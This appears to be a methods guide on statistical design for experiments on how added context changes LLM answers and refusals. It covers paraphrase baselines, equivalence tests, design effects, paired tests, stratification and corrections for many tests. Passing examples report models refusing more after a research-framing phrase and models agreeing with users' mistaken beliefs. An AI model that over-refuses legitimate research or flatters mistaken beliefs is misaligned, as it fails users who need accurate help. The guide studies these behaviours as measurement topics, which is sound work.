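Paraphrases don't always preserve meaning. In one successful match, GPT-5.2 changed a "somewhat intense ache" to a "fairly intense ache", which could matter to a decision about treatment. In the long paraphrase of the same message, it added that the pain was an ache and not a sharp stab, and had the patient ask whether to consider it urgent. Such changes inflate the baseline, so an edit's real effect has to be larger to be detectable.

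Filtering the paraphrases helps, but it can discard many of them. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes a filter that kept a pair of paraphrases only if both still contained the word that marked the person's group, and it rejected most pairs. The filter checks only that word, so people should also read at least a sample of the paraphrases alongside the originals, without knowing how the model answered.

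The MedPerturb reanalysis also has little statistical power because it uses only 100 cases. If the edit and the paraphrase each flip about 10 percent of answers independently, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points. Under the researchers' corrected threshold, the edit's observed flip rate would have to exceed the paraphrase's by about 11 points to be significant. Divergence measures are more sensitive, but they require the probability of each answer, which many commercial models don't provide. Researchers can estimate these probabilities by sampling many answers, though ten samples give a standard error of about 9 points when the true probability is 90 percent.

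### Showing that two effects are nearly equal

A non-significant difference doesn't show that an edit and a paraphrase have the same effect. In the first example, the gender swap flipped 0.8 points more answers than the paraphrase. The p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the true difference could easily be zero or 2 points.

Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that the two effects differ by a meaningful amount. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then tests whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. The two effects are equivalent at the 5 percent level if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for their difference lies within the margin. For the gender swap, that interval runs from about −1 to +3 points, so the data would support equivalence with a margin of 5 points but not with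 one of 2. Researchers must set the margin before they see the results, because afterward they could always choose one wide enough to show equivalence.

Vohra and Ravikiran gave five models applications for jobs, credit and urgent medical care that differed only in the applicant's name. Their margins were the disparities an earlier study had published: 0.067 positions when models ranked applicants and 0.090 points when they rated them from 1 to 5. The first hiring sample was too small to exclude a ranking difference as large as the margin between Black and white applicants, because the interval extended to 0.174 positions. After they added four times as many sets of applicants, the interval extended only to 0.052, inside the margin. They disclose that they decided on the larger sample after seeing the first result. For credit and medical care, they couldn't exclude a ranking disparity of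 the published size.

Ratings can be equivalent without being identical. Black job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants, with a 95 percent interval from 0.002 to 0.092, so the difference is barely significant before correction for multiple tests. But the upper end of the 90 percent interval is 0.084, so the effect is also smaller than the equivalence margin of 0.090. A report should give the interval so that readers can apply their own margin.

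### When the text is inserted

A paraphrase is a poor baseline for inserted text because it rewrites the existing prompt and adds little or no length. The closest equivalent for an insertion is a placebo text in the same place.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, did this by inserting a single word ("White", "Black" or the placebo "standing") before mentions of people in questions with known answers. They measured the change in F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1.

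| Model | "Black" | "Standing" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +0.201 | −0.036 | +0.237 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat | +0.174 | −0.020 | +0.194 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | +0.118 | −0.006 | +0.124 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.016 | +0.022 | −0.006 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.001 | +0.001 | 0.000 |

The effect exceeds the placebo's in only three of the five models, so the average difference of 0.110 describes neither those three nor the other two. A single placebo word is also a weak baseline, because "standing" has its own meaning and another neutral word might have changed the scores differently.

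Length also matters when the control is an inserted sentence. Yang and colleagues compared the MedPerturb edits with placing the fixed sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" before the case. Many of the style edits had significantly larger effects than this sentence, although most did not have larger effects than a matched paraphrase. The style edits changed far more tokens than the sentence added, which probably explains much of the difference.

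Researchers can test whether an insertion meant to be neutral actually is. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) compares 30 answers to each statistics question with the added context against 30 without it. Across 26 models, the differences in the number of correct answers centered near zero. That makes a general bias unlikely, but particular insertions could still help on some questions and hurt on others.

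Paraphrasing the inserted text itself is still useful. If several paraphrases of the burglary transcript raise refusals by similar amounts, the effect doesn't depend on one wording.

### Control phrases for "for AI safety research"

A forum post, *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, describes an experiment that lacks such controls. Four models had to turn harmful queries into safe paraphrases of the same length and technical level, using 100 items and three runs. Adding "for AI safety research" made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave partial or degraded answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on, completed the task. These models are now old, but the design problem is still relevant.

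The post suggests that cautious public models may be less useful for safety research. But the phrase is a compound treatment that adds words, gives a purpose, mentions research, and includes both "AI" and "safety". It may also resemble the excuses people use to get harmful answers. Each control phrase below keeps some of these features and drops others.

| Phrase added | What it keeps | What a difference from the original phrase would suggest |
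|---|---|---|
| "on a rainy Tuesday afternoon" | Extra words | The effect needs more than an insertion |
| "for the company staff newsletter" | A purpose | The kind of purpose matters |
| "for marine biology research" | A research purpose | The field of research matters |
| "for road safety research" | "Safety" and "research" | The mention of AI matters |
| "for AI translation research" | "AI" and "research" | The mention of safety matters |
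| "to support research on AI safety" | The meaning | The exact wording matters |

Every phrase should go in the same place and have the same number of tokens. Each row needs several examples, because a single example, such as marine biology or translation, may have its own effect. A positive check could use "for use in a real attack", which should raise refusals if the experiment can detect a change. Partial answers like those from Gemini 2.5 Flash need their own category, or a scoring program may count them as compliance.

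A hundred items may be too few to show that a feature doesn't matter. Suppose a model refuses 30 percent of the time after the original phrase and 28 percent after "for road safety research". If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, with one answer per item, the 90 percent interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +13 percentage points. To show that the mention of AI changes the refusal rate by less than 5 points in either direction, the experimenter would need more than 450 items, even if the two observed rates were identical.

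## Repeated sampling, paired tests and stratified analysis

An experimenter who needs 500 answers but has only 100 requests can run each request five times. The 500 answers will carry less information than answers to 500 different requests, because answers to the same request tend to agree. How much less depends on how much of the variation is between requests and how much is among answers to the same request.

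### Items, wordings, runs and judges

A model's answers vary across items (the separate requests or questions), wordings of the same item, repeated runs of the same wording, and serving conditions, such as how many other requests the server is handling at once. If a judge model scores the answers, the scores also vary with the choice of judge.

To separate items from runs, let $p_i$ be the probability that the model refuses item $i$, and let $Y$ be 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The variance of a single answer is then

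$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right]$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$ is the variance between items and the other term is the average variance between runs of the same item. Suppose a model refuses half of the items 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.16 lies between items and 0.09 between runs. The share between items, 0.64, is the intraclass correlation, written $r$. It is also the correlation between two runs of the same item.

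Tests with the same average score can differ in how much of the variance comes from differences between questions and how much from differences between runs. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83 percent. The models were more consistent from run to run on word problems about tables than on a task about logical fallacies, and the table problems differed more in difficulty.

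Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend reporting the intraclass correlation beside accuracy, which helps other researchers plan their experiments. They also advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the correlation rises too, which is too strict. If an agent goes from solving the same half of its tasks every time to solving every task 95 percent of the time, its accuracy rises from 50 to 95 percent, but its correlation falls from 1 to 0.

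Estimates of how much wording matters seem to conflict. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions in ways that should not affect the answer, such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases. Variation between versions of the same question made up roughly half of the variance for most open models, and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers ran each version only once, so these figures include ordinary variation between runs and are an upper limit on the effect of wording.

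Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, attributes only 2.7 percent of the variance to wording on MMLU, one of the benchmarks in Brittlebench. Much of the gap probably arises because the Brittlebench figures are shares of the variance in single answers, while Messing's is a share of the variance in the average over 200 questions. A rewording that corrects some answers and spoils others adds variance to single answers, but its effects mostly cancel in the average. Messing's four wordings were also milder, with accuracies between 83.9 and 85.3 percent.

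A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many of the replies. Messing excluded this wording. Counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share for wording from 2.7 to 70 percent.

Researchers need to run every prompt repeatedly to separate the effects of wording from variation between runs. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models 100 times on each of 10 prompts that asked for uses for a plastic bottle.

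| Source of variance | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated run | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The number of ideas varied eight times as much between repeated runs as between prompts. With only one run per prompt, much of that variation would have looked like an effect of the prompt. Some of the prompts gave the model a creative persona or told it to reason in steps, so the 36.4 percent for originality isn't an estimate of sensitivity to rewording. The experiment also used only one object, so it can't show how much results vary between items.

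The choice of judge can matter more than any of these. In Messing's test of 141 safety ratings with three judge models, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance of the average rating, while wording accounted for less than half a percent. Using the same judge in both conditions of a context experiment avoids part of this problem.

### Serving conditions

Servers usually process several requests together in a batch. The batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, and the resulting tiny differences sometimes change a token, even at temperature zero.

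Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, sent the same prompts to three small models alone and in batches. Automated scoring found that 0.51 percent of safety labels changed, such as from refusal to compliance, against 0.14 percent of capability labels, such as from right to wrong. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. Most of the others were scoring errors, for example on reworded refusals. The corrected safety rate is about 0.16 percent, close to the automated figure for capability, so the results give little evidence that batching affects safety in particular.

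In a larger test of 15 models, safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels, so the original difference didn't generalize. The rate of safety label changes ranged from zero to 2.39 percent across models.

Kadadekar also reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed. The ordinary software reproduced 22 of the changes, and software whose calculations don't depend on the batch reproduced none. Without the ordinary rerun as a control, the batch-independent software would appear to have removed 55 changes instead of 22.

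Effects this small can't explain an 8-point difference between a short and a long prompt, but they matter for rare outcomes. The company that serves a model can make a much larger difference. A forum post, *the name is not the model*, describes a gap in refusals between two routes to a model with the same name. Across five runs of each prompt, 36 of 100 decisions changed at least once, but the gap remained. Experimenters should use one route and one batch setting for every condition, and mix short and long prompts in random order. If all the short prompts run on Monday and all the long ones on Tuesday, any change to the service in between is confounded with prompt length.

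### What repeated runs are worth

If an experimenter runs each item $m$ times, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for the same number of independent answers, by a factor known as the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)r$$

For 44 tasks run 10 times each with $r = 0.5$, the design effect is 5.5, so the 440 runs give about as much information as 80 independent runs. If the success rate is 50 percent, its standard error is 5.6 points, whereas treating the runs as independent would give 2.4 points.

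More runs would hardly help, because however many times each task runs, the results can't be more precise than those from running $44/r = 88$ different tasks once each. This limit can be very low for judge models that rate the same answer repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of one item were worth between one and two independent ratings on one test set.

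Repeated runs of the same prompts are especially misleading when the outcome is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that if a model gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time, 299 independent prompts have less than a 5 percent chance of producing none. Suppose instead that 1 percent of prompts always produce a harmful answer and the rest never do. Running 30 prompts 10 times each then gives 300 answers, with a 74 percent chance that none are harmful.

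The calculation also depends on what the claim covers. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Uncertainty about the first comes only from variation between runs, while uncertainty about the second also comes from the choice of questions. The margins of error on the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, reflect only variation between reruns. In Messing's reanalysis, those margins separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models adjacent on the leaderboard, but margins that also covered the choice of tasks and of the software around the model separated none.

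Different items can also be related. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared samples of 100 school mathematics problems. The standard deviation of the score across samples was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. In the second case, the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

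With Qiu's estimate of $r = 0.74$ for problems from one template, the formula predicts an increase by a factor of 2.8, but the measured factor on separate test problems was 3.5. The prediction was too low because the 100-template samples included a large part of a limited pool, which made them unusually stable. After Qiu allowed for this, the prediction matched the measurement.

Requests that share the same added text can also form clusters. If an experimenter writes ten burglary transcripts and puts each before 50 requests, a correlation of only 0.05 between the effects on requests that share a transcript gives a design effect of 3.45. The 500 requests then provide about as much information as 145 independent ones. With a single transcript, the experimenter can't estimate how much the effect would vary between transcripts.

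A common remedy is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole clusters at random and recalculates the result. It needs a fair number of clusters. In Qiu's test with 10 templates, its 95 percent intervals contained the true score 85 percent of the time. In a test on programming tasks that all came from one code repository, the intervals never contained the true score.

Ignoring clusters can make a result look highly significant when there is little evidence for it. According to *Conclusive Report 138-143*, an earlier analysis of the batching data found that a model's type of safety training predicted how often its labels changed (p = 0.008), but the analysis had counted related observations as independent. The corrected p-value was 0.942.

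### McNemar's test for paired answers

Variation between items adds noise to an estimate of a single refusal rate or accuracy. When comparing two conditions, most of this variation cancels out if every item appears in both, because hard items are hard in both.

McNemar's test does this for outcomes with two values. Suppose a model answers 500 questions once after a short prompt and once after a long one:

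| | Right after long prompt | Wrong after long prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after short prompt | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Wrong after short prompt | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 280 | 220 | 500 |

Accuracy falls from 60 to 56 percent. As a paired test, McNemar's uses only the 80 questions whose outcome changed, 50 lost and 30 gained. If the added text made no difference, each of these 80 questions would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

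$$z = \frac{50-30}{\sqrt{50+30}} = 2.24$$

and the p-value is about 0.025. The exact version, which uses the coin-toss probabilities directly, gives about 0.03 and is better when few items change. The 95 percent interval for the loss runs from about 0.5 to 7.5 points.

A test that ignores the pairing treats the two sets of answers as independent. We would then expect about 132 losses and 112 gains. The net loss is still 20, and dividing it by the square root of the 244 total changes gives $z = 1.28$ and a p-value of 0.20.

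Some of the 80 changed answers would have changed if the experimenter had just run the short prompt twice, so the text didn't necessarily affect 80 questions. Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* tested four models on 876 harmful prompts with 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the prompts got both refusals and compliance. Those percentages don't measure how many decisions one rerun would change, because a prompt that a model refuses 95 percent of the time still has a 64 percent chance of at least one compliant answer in 20 independent runs.

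Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions on the same items. *Technical Report 143* used both tests to check whether a model's refusal of a request depends on which other requests are in the same batch, and neither found a significant difference. Kadadekar estimates that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 4.7 points. The experiment also confirmed that the requests had shared a batch in only 22 percent of cases, which would hide an effect if there was one.

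### Repeated runs in a paired comparison

McNemar's test needs one outcome per item in each condition. An experimenter who runs 500 items ten times in each condition shouldn't enter the results as 5,000 pairs. The simplest solution is to average the runs for each item in each condition and compare the 500 pairs of averages with a paired t-test.

Repeated runs are more valuable here than for a single rate, because pairing removes the variation they can't reduce. With $N$ items and $m$ runs per condition, the standard error of the average difference is

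$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_\delta^2 + 2\sigma_w^2/m}{N}}$$

where $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the variance of the true effect between items and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between runs of one item. Take the 44 tasks with a 50 percent success rate and $r = 0.5$, so that $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.125, and suppose that $\sigma_\delta^2$ is 0.02. Going from one run to ten reduces the standard error of the difference from 7.8 points to 3.2. For the success rate in one condition, it falls only from 7.5 to 5.6. New items are still the better purchase if they are available, since 440 tasks run once in each condition would reduce the standard error of the difference to 2.5 points.

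*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found similar gains in comparisons between models on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. The smallest difference that an unpaired comparison with one run per problem can detect is about 11 points. Either pairing the results or averaging many runs reduces this to 8, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang expects larger gains when the two sides of the comparison are more alike, as when one model answers the same question with different context. The data measure only correctness, so the gains could differ for refusals.

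### When every stratum moves against the total

Pairing isn't always possible. The short and long prompts may come from a service's records, where each request appears only once. The two sets can then contain different kinds of requests, as in this invented example:

| Requests | Refused in short prompts | Refused in long prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | −5 points |
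| Severe | 18 of 20 (90%) | 51 of 60 (85%) | −5 points |
| All | 26 of 100 (26%) | 53 of 100 (53%) | +27 points |

The model refuses a smaller share of long prompts than short ones for both mild and severe requests, but a much larger share overall. This is Simpson's paradox, and it happens because severe requests make up 20 percent of the short prompts and 60 percent of the long ones, and the model refuses most severe requests at either length. If the long prompts had the same mix of requests as the short ones, their refusal rate would have been 21 percent, 5 percentage points lower than the rate for short prompts.

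A stratified analysis compares the conditions within each stratum, here mild and severe requests, and then combines the results. The Mantel–Haenszel estimate does this for odds ratios. For each stratum, let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of refusals and other answers in long prompts, $c$ and $d$ the same numbers in short prompts, and $n$ the total. Then

$$\mathrm{OR}_{MH} = \frac{\sum ad/n}{\sum bc/n} = \frac{(2 \times 72)/120 + (51 \times 2)/80}{(38 \times 8)/120 + (9 \times 18)/80} = 0.54$$

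Within strata, the odds of refusal are about half as high for long prompts as for short ones, but this decrease isn't established, because the Mantel–Haenszel test gives a p-value of about 0.3. Ignoring the strata would give an odds ratio of 3.2 and a p-value of about 0.0001, but this apparent increase comes entirely from the mixture of requests.

The estimate is a weighted average of the odds ratios in the strata, 0.47 and 0.63. It is a good summary only when the ratios are similar, so a report should also give the results for each stratum. Testing many strata separately for significance requires a correction for the number of tests.

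Each item in a paired experiment can also be its own stratum, with one answer per condition. The Mantel–Haenszel estimate of the odds ratio is then the number of items that changed in one direction divided by the number that changed in the other. For the 500 questions, the odds ratio for a correct answer is 30/50, or 0.6. With these strata, the Mantel–Haenszel test is the same as McNemar's test.

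### Shuffling the labels within strata

A permutation test estimates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if the condition labels were unrelated to the outcomes. For the refusal example, the test keeps all 200 outcomes fixed and shuffles the labels "short" and "long" among the 120 mild requests, then separately among the 80 severe ones. It does this thousands of times, recalculating the stratified difference after each shuffle. Shuffling within strata preserves the number of severe requests in each condition, so the mix of mild and severe requests can't produce a false effect. The p-value is again about 0.3.

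In a paired experiment, the shuffle swaps the two conditions within each item at random. If each item has several runs, the shuffle must move all of an item's runs in one condition together, because shuffling them separately would treat them as independent.

Hirota, Kanna and colleagues (2026), in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, studied panels of 50 AI agents that estimated the time of an event. Each agent repeatedly revised its estimate after seeing its neighbors' estimates. The researchers measured how unevenly agreement was spread across each panel. They compared settings for the models' reasoning effort, stratifying by whether agents saw five or seven neighbors on each side.

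The comparison of low and medium effort used five panels per setting in each of two strata. There are 252 ways to choose which five of ten panels get the label "low", so the two strata allow 252 × 252 = 63,504 arrangements, and the test covered all of them. The average difference was 0.0012 (p = 0.63). The difference between minimal and low effort was 0.42 (p < 0.0001).

The researchers shuffled whole panels rather than individual answers because the answers within a panel influence one another. A panel that runs for 30 rounds produces about 1,500 answers, but ten panels provide only ten independent observations. Having few panels also limits how strong the evidence can be. One comparison had four panels against three, which allows only 35 arrangements, so its p-value of 0.029 was the smallest possible.

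Hirota and colleagues gave every stratum equal weight, which prevents those with more panels from dominating. But an equally weighted average can hide opposite effects. In another task, panels scored three short prose passages. Between minimal and low effort, the unevenness fell by 0.07 for one passage and by 0.04 for another, but rose by 0.06 for the third. On average it fell by 0.016, which wasn't significant after correction. The researchers also chose these analyses, including the strata, after collecting the data.

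### Groups that the added text can change

Strata have to be based on something fixed before the treatment, such as a severity rating of the bare request. Whether the model complies, answers in the right format or retrieves the evidence is an outcome that follows the added text. The text can therefore change which items fall into groups defined by these outcomes, and comparing conditions within such a group would then compare different items.

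Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. When the model retrieves the evidence, it answers 90 percent of the easy questions and 50 percent of the hard ones correctly, whatever the length of the prompt. Without the evidence, it answers every question incorrectly. The long prompt makes it miss the evidence for 40 of the hard questions.

| | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions with evidence retrieved | 50, of which 45 right | 50, of which 45 right |
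| Hard questions with evidence retrieved | 50, of which 25 right | 10, of which 5 right |
| Accuracy when the evidence was retrieved | 70 of 100 (70%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |
| Accuracy on all questions | 70 of 100 (70%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Among questions for which the model retrieved the evidence, the long prompt appears to improve accuracy by 13 points, even though it didn't help with any question, because it removed most of the hard ones from the comparison.

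Researchers make the same error when they score only the answers their software can read, or rate harmfulness only for answers that complied. If a long context makes a model refuse the most dangerous requests, the remaining answers will look milder on average even if none of them has changed. It is safer to keep every item and count refusals and unreadable answers as outcomes. To measure how well a model reasons once it has the evidence, the experimenter can put the evidence in a new, short prompt in both conditions.

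Technical failures need the same care, because long prompts may time out more often, and dropping the failed runs then changes the mixture of items. A related problem arises in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which measures how consistent an agent's scores are when it makes a genuine attempt. The paper notes that keeping only those runs selects on the outcome and can bias the variance estimate, so it reports the result with and without the restriction.

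Keeping only the questions a model answers correctly in the short condition, on the grounds that it can't lose an ability it never had, also creates a bias. Suppose the model has an 80 percent chance of answering any question correctly in either condition. The selected questions will have an accuracy of 100 percent in the short condition, because they were chosen that way, and about 80 percent in the long one. The 20-point drop is entirely an effect of selection. Experimenters can prevent this bias by using one set of runs to choose the questions and new runs to measure both conditions.

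## Correcting for many tests

An experiment with four prompt lengths, three positions for the evidence, three kinds of padding and five models has 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 180 cells. Suppose the experimenter compares each cell with the same model's short prompt and calls any p-value below 0.05 significant. About nine of the differences will be significant even if the added text has no effect. Even with only 12 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent.

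### Three corrections on eight p-values

The usual remedy is to replace the threshold of 0.05 with stricter ones. Three methods are common, and for $m$ tests they work as follows:

- Bonferroni's method compares every p-value with 0.05/$m$.
- Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with 0.05/$m$, then compares the next with 0.05/($m$ − 1), and so on. It stops at the first failure.
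- The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the $i$-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × $i/m$. It finds the largest p-value that passes and accepts it along with all the smaller ones, including any that missed their own thresholds.

In this invented example, an experimenter has run eight tests. Bold type marks the thresholds at which each method finds a significant result.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
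|---|---|---|---|
| .001 | **.0063** | **.0063** | **.0063** |
| .007 | .0063 | **.0071** | **.0125** |
| .012 | .0063 | .0083 | **.0188** |
| .020 | .0063 | .0100 | **.0250** |
| .030 | .0063 | .0125 | **.0313** |
| .041 | .0063 | .0167 | .0375 |
| .20 | .0063 | .0250 | .0438 |
| .60 | .0063 | .0500 | .0500 |
| Significant results | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Without any correction, six results would be significant.

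Bonferroni's and Holm's methods both limit the chance of any false positive among the eight tests to 5 percent. Holm's always finds at least as many significant results, so the main advantage of Bonferroni's is that it is easier to apply to confidence intervals. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results, to 5 percent. This limit applies to the average over repetitions of the whole experiment, so a particular list of five findings could contain no false positives or several.

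Software often reports adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of whether models' preferences are consistent, gives the Benjamini–Hochberg version:

$$q_{(i)} = \min_{j \ge i} \frac{m\,p_{(j)}}{j}$$

Here $p_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th smallest p-value. For the sixth result in the table, the adjusted value is 0.041 × 8/6 = 0.055, just above the significance threshold.

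The choice between the two kinds of control depends on how much harm a false positive would do. If a company will change its product because of one significant result, or a paper's main claim depends on one, the experimenter should control the chance of any false positive. When the experimenter is using the tests to pick conditions for a follow-up experiment, a few false positives do little harm, and it is better to control the false discovery rate.

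### Choosing the family

A correction controls false positives across a set of tests, called a family. A sensible family contains every test that could have led to the claim. If the claim is that long contexts change refusals in at least one model with at least one type of padding, the family is all 180 tests. If the experimenter chose one model, length and padding in advance and the claim is only about that combination, the family is that one test.

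The reanalysis of medical advice by Yang and colleagues shows how much it matters which tests are corrected together. They found 5 of 120 tests significant using Bonferroni's method within groups of 12, which set the threshold at 0.05/12, or about 0.004. There were ten groups, one for each combination of five measures of change and two models. If no edit had a larger effect than its matched paraphrase, each group would have up to a 5 percent chance of a false positive, and ten independent groups would have up to a 40 percent chance of at least one. Treating all 120 tests as one family would have lowered the threshold to about 0.0004.

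The small families of tests don't weaken Yang and colleagues' main conclusion that most of the effects disappear, because a stricter threshold would have left even fewer significant results. But correction also makes it easier to claim that there is no effect, so a study that makes this claim should publish its uncorrected p-values and test for equivalence.

Splitting tests into many families can undo much of the protection that correction gives against false positives. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which compares how human and model writing varies over time, describes 30 families of 20 tests and uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method within each. Even if none of the 600 differences were real, one or two families would be likely to contain a false positive.

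With the Benjamini–Hochberg method, a smaller family of tests can make the correction stricter. Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, studied ways to filter an assistant's stored memories about a user before they enter the prompt. One family had eight tests, two for each of four models. They tested whether filtering reduced agreement with users' mistaken beliefs and whether it stopped memories from leaking into unrelated topics. The result for mistaken beliefs on the model Kimi K2.6 had a p-value of 0.019, the third smallest, so its adjusted value was 0.019 × 8/3 = 0.051. If the family had included only the four tests of mistaken beliefs, the adjusted value would have been 0.071. Two of the leakage tests had tiny p-values, which moved the Kimi result down the ranking, where the threshold is more lenient. An experimenter could exploit this by adding tests of effects already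 known to be real, so positive checks don't belong in the family.

### When the tests share data

The figure of 46 percent assumes independent tests, but tests in a context experiment often use the same answers. For example, four of Yang and colleagues' five significant results come from Jensen–Shannon divergence and the closely related Kullback–Leibler divergence on the same two medical questions. The software calculates both measures from the same probabilities, so a chance fluctuation in them would probably affect both measures. The five results are therefore closer to two findings than to five.

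The 40 percent chance of a false positive across the ten groups also assumes that the groups are independent. If the five measures always agreed, there would be only two independent groups, one for each model, and the chance would be about 10 percent. The true chance is somewhere in between.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and compared every pair with six uncorrected tests. At least one test gave a false positive in 19.2 percent of the simulations, compared with the 26.5 percent expected from six independent tests. The rate is lower partly because a model that happens to do well affects all three of its comparisons.

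Sharing a short-prompt baseline also makes false positives cluster. Suppose 12 long conditions have no real effect and the experimenter compares each with the same baseline, measured equally precisely. The chance of at least one false positive is then about 32 percent. The expected number is still 12 × 0.05 = 0.6, as with independent tests, so false positives occur in fewer experiments but in larger groups. Experiments with any false positives have 1.9 on average, compared with 1.3 for independent tests. If several long conditions all look harmful, the reason may therefore be that their shared baseline scored unusually well by chance.

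Bonferroni's and Holm's methods are valid under any dependence between tests, although they are stricter than necessary when tests overlap. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and common kinds of positive dependence. A version that covers every kind of dependence divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/$m$, which is about 2.7 for eight tests. This version would leave only one significant result in the table above.

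Resampling methods can recover some of the lost power by estimating how the tests vary together. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared eleven strategies in simulations. On continuous scores, the power to detect the best condition was 39 percent with Bonferroni's method, 41 percent with Holm's and 42 percent with the Romano–Wolf resampling method. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items, but the gain over Holm's simpler method was small.

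### Selection that leaves no trace in the p-value

A correction works only if the experimenter counts every test. Suppose someone writes 11 equally good prompts, tries them all and reports only the best. Its uncorrected p-value doesn't account for the other ten. The largest of 11 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt will appear about 1.6 standard errors better than average. With 200 questions and a true accuracy of 80 percent, this is about 4.5 points. If all the prompts are tested on the same questions, and half of the variance comes from differences in question difficulty, it is still about 3 points. The best-phrase results for EmotionPrompt have this upward bias.

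In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and measured the resulting selection bias. Each round produced four candidates, and the software kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. With 16 selection questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on other questions, and with 256 the gap was 1 to 5 points. Experimenters who use a program to improve their prompts have the same problem. With 16 questions, validation scores overstated the improvement by up to 26 points for the program GEPA and up to 7 for MIPROv2.

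Using the prompt with the highest score can still be reasonable. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on selection in randomized experiments, notes that the loss from choosing a worse treatment depends only on which treatment is chosen, not on how inflated its estimate is. But reporting the winning score as the prompt's expected performance is an error.

Experimenters can make the same kind of selection after the data are in. Four lengths, three judge models and two rules for excluding unreadable answers allow 24 analyses of one experiment, and each may be easy to defend by itself. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models judge 600 answers to hard questions. The judges were right 96.5 percent of the time on average, but the share of their errors that accepted a wrong answer differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. If two judges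 with that difference each made errors on 3.5 percent of the same answers, the accuracy they measured would differ by about 4 points. An experimenter who tries several judges and keeps the one that gives the largest contrast is selecting partly for that judge's errors, even if the same judge scores both conditions.

Choosing the judge in advance prevents this selection but doesn't correct the judge's errors. In Arawjo's simulations of five-point ratings, tests on uncorrected judge scores gave the most false positives when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, which many researchers would consider excellent. Bonferroni's method can't fix p-values that are already wrong. Arawjo recommends correcting the scores with human labels for a random sample of at least 15 items.

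### Registering the main contrast

Registering an analysis means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. For a context experiment, the plan should name one main contrast, such as refusals after the full burglary transcript minus refusals after neutral filler of the same length. It should also fix the model version, prompts, lengths, judge, number of items, exclusion rules and statistical test. Abeliuk and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* that researchers should choose their outcome measures in advance, so that they don't report only the significant ones.

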